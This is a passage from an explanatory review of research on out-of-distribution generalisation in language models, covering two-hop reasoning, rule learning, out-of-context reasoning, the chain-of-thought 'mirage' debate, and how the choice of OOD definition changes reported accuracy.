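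The exposed group's results are harder to interpret. Some of the success may be recall, because a sentence such as "Ana's friend was born in 1984" directly answers a two-hop question. The paper concludes that the material probably taught the model associations about particular people, not a reusable way of combining facts. Neither group ever scored above 2 per cent on three-step questions, which supports this view.

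The paper also calls exposure to combined facts "a necessary condition" for this kind of reasoning. This claim is too general, because the looped models of Zhang and colleagues answered many OO questions without such exposure to the facts involved. The experiment also can't distinguish between the two steps, because friends and enemies always belong to the same group. Both facts behind every held-out question therefore lack exposure, as in an OO question. If a held-out person had an exposed friend, the question would be an OI question, and the results for symbols suggest that a standard model might learn to answer it.

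### Known words in reversed roles

A model may also have to apply a rule to familiar words in unfamiliar roles. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained models on short patterns. In an ABA pattern, the third word repeats the first, and in an ABB pattern it repeats the second. A model should complete "tin rug" with "tin" after the example "fig oak fig", and with "rug" after "fig oak oak".

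In some versions of the training data, half of the words only ever played role A and the other half only role B. A model could then use a shortcut instead of comparing words, repeating the fourth word if the third always played role A and the fifth word otherwise. The test used the same words and rule as training but swapped the roles of the two sets, so the shortcut always gave the wrong answer.

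The models' success depended on the variety of the training data. Models trained with a vocabulary of 100 words did well on new patterns that kept the usual roles but failed when the roles were reversed. Models trained with 10,000 words also got the reversed patterns right. A likely reason is that learning a separate role for each of 10,000 words is harder than learning to compare them.

The reversed test doesn't rule out every shortcut. A model could check which set the third word belongs to and repeat the incomplete pattern's word from that set. It would answer correctly both in training and after the swap, without detecting that one word repeats another.

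Li and Webb therefore also tested whether the models represented the rule internally. They averaged the internal vectors at the third word over many ABA examples and over many ABB examples, then used the difference between the two averages to switch a model's internal state from one rule to the other without changing the words. If the answer changed to the one the other rule requires, the model must have been using an internal representation of the rule. The answer changed in this way in none of the trials with a vocabulary of 50 words, in 5 per cent with 100 words and in nearly all with 500 or more. Teaching ten rules instead of two raised the rate for 100 words from 5 to 95 per cent. In a separate experiment, the rate fell from 98 per cent to almost zero as the share of words with a fixed role rose from none to all.

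These figures describe models when they first became accurate. When Li and Webb continued training the models with small vocabularies, many switched to representing the rule, much as in grokking. With 50 words, a model with 86 million parameters became accurate quickly but took about 6.5 times as many steps to represent the rule. A model with half a million parameters took longer to become accurate, but by then it already represented the rule. Li and Webb suggest that it was too small for the statistical solution. An accurate model may therefore be relying on word statistics, and a larger model is not necessarily less likely to do so.

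Architecture made little difference on the pattern task. Even a simple network without attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a Transformer, showed the same signs of having learned a rule. Architecture mattered more for two-hop questions, where models almost always failed without looped layers and often succeeded with them. A plausible reason for the difference is that the prompt in the pattern task contains everything the model needs, so the model does not have to look up a stored fact partway through its calculation.

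### Out-of-context reasoning

Answering a two-hop question directly is one form of out-of-context reasoning. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, defines this as reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning without that reasoning appearing in the context window, the text available to the model as it writes. He gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that immediately answers "Camilo José Cela" has presumably combined her birth year, 1989, with the winner for that year. If it first writes "Taylor Swift was born in 1989", the reasoning is in context.

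The term also covers conclusions that a model draws from many training examples. For example, if a model trains on pairs of numbers produced by an unnamed function and can later state the function without seeing any of the pairs in its prompt, it has reasoned out of context in Evans's sense.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that this ability also produces false statements. They fine-tuned five models with seven to nine billion parameters on facts about people with invented names. The training data gave one fact about every person, such as the city where the person lives. For a fifth of the people, it also gave a second fact that always went with the first, such as the language spoken there. The models then had to supply the second fact for everyone else.

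All five models did this almost perfectly for real pairs of cities and languages. The researchers then paired unrelated facts, such as a country and a programming language. The models often learned these connections too, sometimes from only four people per pairing. Huang and colleagues call the first result generalisation and the second hallucination, and attribute both to the same tendency to associate facts that occur together.

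The evidence for the second half of this claim is uneven. The score is the average rank of the expected answer among ten candidates, where 0 means the model always put it first. A model that learned only that the answer must be one of the five programming languages, and ordered those at random, would score 2. For the real cities and languages, the scores were between 0 and 0.13. Of the 20 results for arbitrary pairings, 17 were better than 2, but several only slightly. Qwen-2-7B scored 4.55 when the researchers matched cities with the wrong languages. Pretraining had presumably taught it the right ones, which would help with the true pairings and hinder it with the false ones.

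"Hallucination" is also an odd word for this result. If everyone in the training data who lives in one country writes Java, it is reasonable to guess that the next person from that country does too. Because the people are invented, nothing makes the guess false, and the scoring counts it as correct. The danger is that a model may apply a coincidence in its fine-tuning data to people for whom it does not hold.

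Huang and colleagues also analyse a much simpler, one-layer Transformer to explain why so few examples are enough. A matrix in the layer turns what the model reads into scores for the possible answers. One version of the model learns this matrix directly, and another learns it as the product of two smaller pieces, as real Transformers do. Both versions can represent the same functions, and both fitted the training data perfectly, but only the second could supply the missing facts.

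The reason lies in which of the many perfect solutions training prefers. When the model learns the matrix directly, training favours small individual entries. Entries that would link a new person to a second fact have no effect on the training data, so they stay at zero. When it learns a product, training minimises the sum of the matrix's singular values, which favours a few patterns that many people share. If two people live in Paris, it is cheaper to treat them alike. The model then gives the right second fact a higher score than any wrong one, by a margin of at least

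min(√(m₁/m₂), 1)

where m₁ is the number of people in each city for whom the training data give both facts, and m₂ is the number for whom they give only the city. For comparison, training guarantees a margin of at least 1 on the examples it includes. With 4 people of the first kind and 16 of the second, the margin for the new people is at least 0.5. It stays above zero even if m₁ is 1, so a single example is enough in theory. The formula does not depend on whether one fact causes the other.

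This result fits quite well with the failures on two-hop questions, although it seems to contradict them. The step from Raul to Paris is new, but the training data already links Paris to French in examples about other people. The task resembles an OI question, which Zhang and colleagues' standard model eventually learned to answer.

### From small models to large ones

The main reason to think these results apply to large models is that size has made little difference so far. Wang, Yue and colleagues found that larger models learned in fewer steps but failed in the same way. The study of invented biographies tested three models with 124 to 774 million parameters, and each correctly answered 1 per cent of the two-hop questions about held-out people. But even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards.

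The training data differ as well. Web text mentions well-known facts in many settings, so the upper layers of a large model have probably been trained on most of them. Many pages combine 1989 with other events, for instance, so the Taylor Swift question may well be equivalent to an II question. A large model could therefore answer it without contradicting the experiments on small models. The failure should be most common for obscure facts that appear only as bare statements, but nobody outside the companies can identify these with confidence.

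Real data may also contain too few combined facts for grokking. Zhang and colleagues put the minimum at about 5.4 two-hop questions per fact, and cite an estimate of roughly 0.5 for a common question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia. To test their looped model on real facts, they had to select an unusually dense part of Wikidata.

There is also direct evidence that lack of practice with the second fact can't be the whole explanation in large models. In almost half of the failures that Yao and colleagues collected from two pretrained models, the model had used the same second fact successfully in another two-hop question, which should not happen in an IO failure. The cause in these cases may lie in the first step, for example if the model identifies the bridge entity too late.

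The researchers are mostly cautious about their findings. Ye and colleagues describe theirs as preliminary guidance. Li and Webb's models reproduced only some of the mechanisms that earlier research had found in large models. They developed the part that infers a rule from an example, but applied the rule by a different method. Evans advises readers to start with Ryan Greenblatt's recent blog posts on multi-hop reasoning, which Evans considers a notable update on past work. The small models are best seen as a demonstration that a network can know two facts and a rule but be unable to use them together, and as a source of explanations to test on larger models.

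### Writing out the steps

If the model fails because it identifies Finn too late, writing out his name should help. Once "Finn" is part of the text, the lower layers, which store when he was born, process it like any other input. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained to write out the intermediate step answered nearly 100 per cent of OO questions correctly. Those models were more accurate than the looped models but, unlike them, needed training examples that named the bridge entity.

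Writing out the reasoning largely removes the failure on two-hop questions of this kind. But training on written steps does not by itself teach a model to answer without them. In the study of invented biographies, a model trained on sentences that named the friend still scored 2 per cent when it answered directly.

Writing out the steps is less useful when the model doesn't know which steps to take. Wang, Yue and colleagues constructed a harder comparison task in which the ages of the two people being compared are never stated. The model has to search tens of thousands of facts for two other people who link them through a chain of comparisons. Given the facts in its prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right one of three answers in 28.7 per cent of cases when it answered directly. When it wrote out its reasoning, it was right in 11.3 per cent of cases, mostly because it concluded that the question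 could not be decided. A small Transformer trained on the same facts for a very long time got 99.3 per cent right without writing out any reasoning.

Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, and current models, which train extensively on long written reasoning, would probably do much better. The task is still a useful contrast to the two-hop questions, where the next step is obvious once a model has written "Eva's friend is Finn". In this task, each person appears in dozens or hundreds of facts, and most of them don't help the model reach the answer.

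## How the choice of definition changes the result

The same set of answers can support very different claims about OOD generalisation, depending on the definition. In the invented example, suppose as before that the model learns the atomic facts in pretraining and practises two-hop questions only in fine-tuning. The table classifies each test item under each definition, where "ID" means in-distribution.

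| Item | Statistical | Relative to a stage | Structural | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Carla's friend's birth year | ID, because the test writer chose it the same way as the training questions | OOD for pretraining, which had no questions; ID for fine-tuning | ID, because two-hop training used both facts | Very close: only a name differs from a training question |
| B: Eva's friend's birth year | OOD, because the training questions left out facts like Finn's birth year | OOD for pretraining (new form) and fine-tuning (new use of a fact) | OOD, because no training question chained another fact to Finn's birth year | Very close in wording |
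| C: Gina's friend's birth year | ID, if Hugo's birth year is missing by chance | Same as A, but neither stage contains the answer | No verdict, because no rule leads to the answer | Very close in wording |
| D: Ana's friend's birth year, with typos | OOD, because the corpus has no typos | OOD for both stages, but ID for pretraining on real web text | ID, because the facts and the rule are the same | Far in spelling, identical in meaning |
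| E: birth year of the friend of Carla's friend | OOD, because the corpus has no three-step questions | OOD for both stages | OOD, because the chain is longer than any in training | Close in wording, further in number of steps |

Suppose the test has 100 questions like each of items A to E. The model correctly answers 95 of those like A, 5 like B, none like C, 80 like D and 5 like E. Its "OOD accuracy" could be any of the following.

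| What counts as OOD | Questions | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn from a different distribution | B, D, E | 30 |
| Unlike the pretraining data | All five kinds | 37 |
| Needs the rule in a way that no training example did | B, E | 5 |
| Furthest from training in spelling | D | 80 |
| Furthest from training in number of steps | E | 5 |

From the same 500 answers, a company could accurately report that its model answers 80% of OOD questions correctly, while a critic using a different definition of OOD generalisation could accurately report that it fails 95% of the time.

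All the differences in this table come from which questions the test includes. A definition can also change which errors count. If it doesn't count missing facts as failures to generalise, questions like C are excluded and the result changes from 37 to 46 per cent. The same choice accounted for the difference between 45 and 70 per cent in the earlier example of sorting errors.

The choice of baseline also affects how a result looks. The 80 per cent score on questions with typos is 15 percentage points below the score on ordinary questions, or a relative loss of 16 per cent. Similarly, the high navigation score that Chu and colleagues' model reached after reinforcement learning is less impressive when compared with its starting score.

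### Two models that swap places

Most research on fine-tuned language models uses a single OOD test set per task. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined whether success on one such set correlates with success on others. They used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned two families of open models, OPT and OLMo2, on up to 128 examples from one dataset, then tested them on seven other datasets.

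The table shows the accuracy of the largest model in each family after fine-tuning on 128 examples from SNLI, averaged over three runs. Guessing would score 50 per cent on every test.

| Test set | OPT 30B (per cent) | OLMo2 32B (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 65.4 |
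| WNLI | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 |

OPT appears to generalise much better if the only test is SciTail, which consists of science questions, but worse if the only test is PAWS, where it does no better than guessing. This reversal is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, because the standard deviation across runs was below 6 points for all four scores and the models swapped places in the same way after fine-tuning on MNLI.

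All seven test sets are OOD under the statistical definition, but they differ from SNLI in different ways. In Farquhar and Gal's terms, SciTail looks like a related distribution, while researchers built HANS and PAWS to expose particular weaknesses. PAWS contains pairs of sentences that share nearly all their words but may differ in meaning, such as "She flew from Leeds to Paris" and "She flew from Paris to Leeds". OPT may rely more on shared words, which would help with many science questions and be useless on PAWS. That is a guess, but it shows why the average over the seven sets (64 per cent for OPT and 70 for OLMo2) doesn't settle which model generalises better, since the average depends on how many tests of each kind it includes.

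Boglioni and colleagues also looked for links between test sets within a single model's training. Scores on two OOD sets will usually rise together during fine-tuning simply because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, they calculated partial correlations:

1. Save the model at several points (checkpoints) during fine-tuning, and measure its accuracy on the in-distribution test and on each OOD test.
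2. For each OOD test, fit a curve that predicts the OOD accuracy from the in-distribution accuracy.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual OOD accuracy at each checkpoint. The remainder, or residual, is how much better or worse the model did than its in-distribution accuracy would suggest.
4. Calculate the correlation between the residuals for two OOD tests.

Here is an example with invented numbers and a straight line as the curve. The line predicts the same accuracy for both tests.

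| Checkpoint | In-distribution accuracy | Predicted OOD accuracy | Test 1 | Residual | Test 2 | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 52 | +2 | 48 | −2 |
| 2 | 70 | 55 | 53 | −2 | 57 | +2 |
| 3 | 80 | 60 | 58 | −2 | 62 | +2 |
| 4 | 90 | 65 | 67 | +2 | 63 | −2 |

Both OOD scores rise throughout, and their ordinary correlation is about 0.77. Their partial correlation is −1, because whenever the model does better than expected on one test, it does worse than expected on the other.

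In the real data, Boglioni and colleagues found no general pattern. Two test sets could have a positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and the correlations were not stronger in larger models. Some of this variation is probably noise. OPT 30B scored at chance on PAWS, for instance, and when a model never learns a task, its residuals are mostly random. The swap between OPT and OLMo2 is therefore stronger evidence that one OOD test is not enough.

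The experiment covers only one task and models of up to 32 billion parameters. Boglioni and colleagues could not establish whether the test sets were in the models' pretraining data. Their checks were mostly inconclusive, though they suggest that neither family had memorised the answers outright. If OLMo2's pretraining data included many pairs like those in PAWS, the test was less novel for OLMo2 than for OPT, even though both were fine-tuned on the same data.

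### Programs at a known distance from the training data

Researchers can be certain what a model saw in pretraining if they generate all the data themselves. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) listed about seven million small arithmetic programs with at most six operations each, such as sin(x) + x × x. They trained Transformers from scratch to write a program given 1,000 pairs of its inputs and outputs. An answer counts as correct if it gives the right output for every input, even if it differs from the original program.

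The distance between programs was measured in two ways. Syntactic distance measures how differently the programs are written, using small fragments of their structure. Semantic distance measures how differently they behave, using the shapes of their output curves. Two programs can therefore be far apart in syntax but close in behaviour, or the reverse.

In one experiment, Voigt and colleagues tested density shift with three training sets of a million programs each. They drew the "semantic" set evenly across output curves and the "syntactic" set evenly across program structures. The "diverse" set covered both distinct behaviours and distinct ways of writing them. The table shows the percentage that the models solved at the first attempt.

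| Training set | Diverse test | Semantic test | Syntactic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | 19.3 | 18.9 | 19.5 |
| Semantic | 9.9 | 30.5 | 10.6 |
| Syntactic | 15.5 | 13.2 | 18.4 |

The diverse model scored about 19 per cent on all three tests. The semantic model got the highest score in the table on the test that resembled its training set, but fell to about 10 per cent on the other two. Harder questions can't explain the fall, because the diverse model scored about the same on every test. The semantic model is the better choice if future problems will resemble its training set, and the diverse model is better if they may not.

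The other experiment tested programs outside the support of the training distribution. For each distance measure, Voigt and colleagues found the centre of all the programs, trained a model on programs from the 80 per cent nearest to it, and tested the model on the remaining 20 per cent. The score was 13.1 per cent both inside and outside the training region when distance was measured by behaviour, but fell from 18.8 per cent inside to 13.0 per cent outside when it was measured by syntax.

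The abstract describes this as "a performance drop of over 30%", which is relative to the starting score. The absolute drop is 5.8 percentage points. The choice between relative and absolute figures can also change whether the drop seems to grow or shrink when the test conditions change. When the model had ten attempts per problem, its score fell from 41.6 to 30.5 per cent. The absolute drop almost doubled to 11.1 percentage points, but the relative drop shrank to about 27 per cent.

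The semantic model's fall from 30.5 to 9.9 per cent is much larger on either measure, although it happened within the support. Moving outside the support therefore does not necessarily reduce performance more than changing frequencies within it. The syntax result is also hard to interpret because the most unusual program structures may be inherently difficult. Comparison with a model trained on such programs would show how much of the drop is due to unfamiliarity.

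These results give some support to defining OOD by distance from the training data. When the test problems came from a different distribution, those the models solved were on average closer to a training program than those they failed. But a program can be outside the training region in syntax and inside it in behaviour, so whether it counts as OOD depends on which distance is used. Voigt and colleagues suggest that large models' apparent reasoning about code is often interpolation between a huge number of known programs. Their evidence is indirect, since their largest model had eight layers and wrote each program without intermediate steps.

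### Is chain-of-thought reasoning a mirage?

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, which trained models to transform strings of letters, concludes that such reasoning is "a brittle mirage that vanishes when it is pushed beyond training distributions". The evidence for this very broad claim depends heavily on what counts as OOD and which errors count as failures.

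The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with four layers and vectors of 32 numbers. Its layers contain about 50,000 parameters by the usual rule of thumb, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. The model learned to apply two operations in a row to every possible string of four letters. If F1 shifts each letter by 13 places and F2 moves the first letter to the end, the earlier example is written "APPL [F1] [F2]". The intermediate string is NCCY and the answer is CCYN.

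The model got every in-distribution problem right. When it was trained only on "[F2] [F2]" and tested on "[F1] [F1]", it got none right. The paper counts this as a failure to generalise, but nothing in the training data indicates what F1 means. As with the word "grandfriend", the model lacked a definition and could not have worked it out by reasoning. The "partially OOD" test has the same problem, because one of its two operations is also new.

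The composition test is much better evidence. The model trained on "[F1] [F2]", "[F2] [F1]" and "[F2] [F2]", so both operations had appeared in both positions during training. On "[F1] [F1]" it scored 0.01 per cent. It always wrote the intermediate string correctly, but then apparently applied F2 instead of F1. For APPL, this would give NCCY and then CCYN, whereas applying F1 twice should give APPL again. The few correct answers probably came from strings such as ANAN, on which F1 and F2 have the same effect. There are 26 such strings, about 0.006 per cent of the total.

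This is a real failure to apply known operations in a new order, but the training data made it easy to learn the wrong rule. Every training problem that started with F1 continued with F2, so the rule "after F1, do F2" fitted all the data. Li and Webb's results suggest that more varied training data make such shortcuts less likely. Training on dozens of operations in hundreds of orders would be a fairer test of whether chain-of-thought reasoning can generalise.

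In another test, a model trained on two operations in the order "[F1] [F2]" had to solve "[F2] [F1]". Its accuracy was 100 per cent if only the final answer counts, but 0 per cent if the intermediate strings must also be right. The order of these two operations doesn't affect the answer, so the model could write the intermediate strings for the order it knew and still get the right answer. When the researchers used two operations whose order does matter, the model got no answers right.

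The models also scored zero on the length tests. A model trained only on four-letter strings failed on strings of three and five letters, and one trained only on examples with two operations failed on examples with one or three. These results resemble those of the small Transformers that ignored the thousands digit, because nothing in the training data showed that length could vary. Scores improved when the researchers arranged the training text so that the model saw strings of different lengths.

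The format tests added, removed or replaced tokens at random in the problems. With 5 per cent noise, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, a much larger pretrained model, fell from 100 to 32 per cent. However, in the main experiments, nearly all of the loss in accuracy came from noise in the letters or the names of the operations, rather than elsewhere in the prompt. Replacing a letter in a string such as APPL changes the problem as well as its format, so the drop is weak evidence that models are sensitive to format.

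The researchers then fine-tuned the small model on examples of the new operations. It quickly learned to handle them from about 0.015 per cent of the new data, which would be some 70 of the 456,976 strings. The researchers call fine-tuning a "patch" that slightly enlarges what is in-distribution for the model. That is right if the reference data include the 70 strings. Relative to the original training, however, the model learned an operation from 70 examples and applied it to hundreds of thousands of other strings, which Chollet would count as efficient learning.

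The paper also states a theorem that reasoning fails exponentially once a task's novelty passes a threshold. The proof assumes that each new element multiplies the chance of success by a factor below 1, which amounts to assuming the exponential decline. The threshold is ln(π₀)/κ, where π₀ is the in-distribution success rate and κ is a positive constant. Since π₀ can't exceed 1, this threshold is zero or negative, so the theorem does not identify a point at which reasoning starts to fail.

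### Replies to the paper

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke makes three objections to the paper. He argues that its model, which he puts at about 600,000 parameters, is too small to reason. He also argues that applying a fixed series of operations is computation, not reasoning, because it never requires choosing between approaches or abandoning a bad one. Finally, he objects that the paper compares models with an ideal reasoner instead of with people, who also struggle outside the fields they know.

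The objection about size is now weaker, because the current version of *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* repeats the main tests on larger models, including two pretrained ones. On the composition test, Llama 3 8B scored 8.5 per cent and Qwen3-14B 0.01 per cent, although both had perfect scores in-distribution. The results show that narrow training can produce narrow skills even in a large model. But these models were also solving letter problems in a fixed format, so the results give little evidence of how well large models reason in ordinary language.

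Goedecke is right that the task leaves out much of what people mean by reasoning, but carrying out known steps in a new order is a basic part of solving most problems, so a failure to do so would matter. The comparison with people is more useful than he suggests, because people would probably fail some of the tests and pass others. Nobody could apply an operation they had never seen explained or demonstrated, but most people who had worked through examples of "[F1] [F2]", "[F2] [F1]" and "[F2] [F2]" would have little trouble with "[F1] [F1]". A human baseline would therefore remove the unfair part of the evidence and make the composition result more striking.

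Other researchers have reached almost the opposite conclusion about chain-of-thought reasoning by treating novelty differently. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, consider tasks that are OOD as a whole although each step is in-distribution. For example, a model might learn to translate English into French and French into German, and then have to translate English into German by way of French. They prove that, for a task of T steps,

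R ≤ (B·k / log 2) × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)

R is the expected loss on the final answer, R₁ to R_T are the expected losses on the separate steps, k is the number of tokens per step, and B is the largest loss a prediction can have.

A model that gets the chain wrong must make a first mistake at some step. If it prefers a wrong token there, the right one has a probability of at most one half, which gives a loss of at least log 2 on that token, or at least (log 2)/k averaged over the k tokens of the step. A model with a low average loss on a step therefore can't make many mistakes there, and the chance of a mistake anywhere in the chain is at most the sum of the chances for all the steps. If each of ten steps goes wrong 0.5 per cent of the time, the whole chain goes wrong at most 5 per cent of the time, even if the model has seen no examples of the complete task.

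Liang and colleagues found that models trained with written steps could handle longer chains and new combinations in artificial sequence tasks and in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) gives a similar example from arithmetic. A model trained only on single-digit products, multiplication by 10 and addition can work out 7 × 26 as 7 × 2 × 10 + 7 × 6.

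The theorem is consistent with the failures on letter strings. If the steps themselves come from a different distribution, Liang and colleagues have to add a term for the difference at each step, similar to the divergence d in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. An operation that the model has never seen makes this term large.

Whether a reasoning step counts as OOD depends on how much of the earlier text one includes in it. In the composition test, the model failed when it had to apply F1 to NCCY, which it had just written. That step alone was familiar, because the model had applied F1 to strings such as PPLA as the second step of "[F2] [F1]". But the model could also read the original prompt, which contained the unfamiliar sequence "[F1] [F1]", and the text as a whole was new. If it had been able to read only "NCCY [F1]", it might well have got the answer right. Liang and colleagues found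 that it was crucial for the written steps to keep explicit track of the current state.

*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) found that training with written steps improved OOD results on tasks such as comparison and sorting. On one harder task, which required keeping several sets of candidates and finding what they had in common, models failed on OOD data with or without written steps. These results suggest that chain-of-thought reasoning can extend what a model has learned when the model can reuse familiar steps, though it does not always do so, and that "mirage" is too strong a word for it.

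The dispute also concerns whether written steps reflect how a model reaches its answer. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell says chain-of-thought training improves accuracy, but the text isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model. If so, scores for answers and scores for steps measure different things.

### What a paper would have to report

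Two papers that both report "30 per cent OOD accuracy" may have measured quite different abilities. To make their results comparable, each would have to report at least the following:

- **The reference data.** The paper should name every stage of training, including any examples in the prompt, and say for each whether the test is familiar, new or of unknown status.
- **What is new about the test and what stays the same.** "Two-hop questions whose second fact appeared only as a bare statement" is a usable description. "OOD two-hop questions" is not, since small models scored over 80 per cent or almost zero depending on which of the two facts lacked practice.
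- **Whether the model had what it needed.** This means separate scores for the facts and definitions behind each question, tested in the direction and language that the question requires.
- **How the researchers scored the answers.** They should say whether the written steps had to be right, how they treated "I don't know", how many attempts the model had, and what software or tools it could use.
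- **The scores behind any difference.** A drop of 30 per cent is hard to interpret without the two original scores, the score for guessing, the score before the training under study, and the variation between runs.
- **How hard the test is when it is familiar.** Where researchers can afford it, they should train a second model on examples of the held-out kind. If that model fails too, the questions may simply be too hard for a model of that type.

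Publishing the answer to every question, labelled by question type, would help most. A reader who doesn't regard typos as OOD could then remove the questions with typos and recalculate the score, as with the 500 invented answers. But recalculating can't make up for types of question that a test left out. If one paper tested only typos and the other only longer chains of reasoning, their results would still not be comparable.
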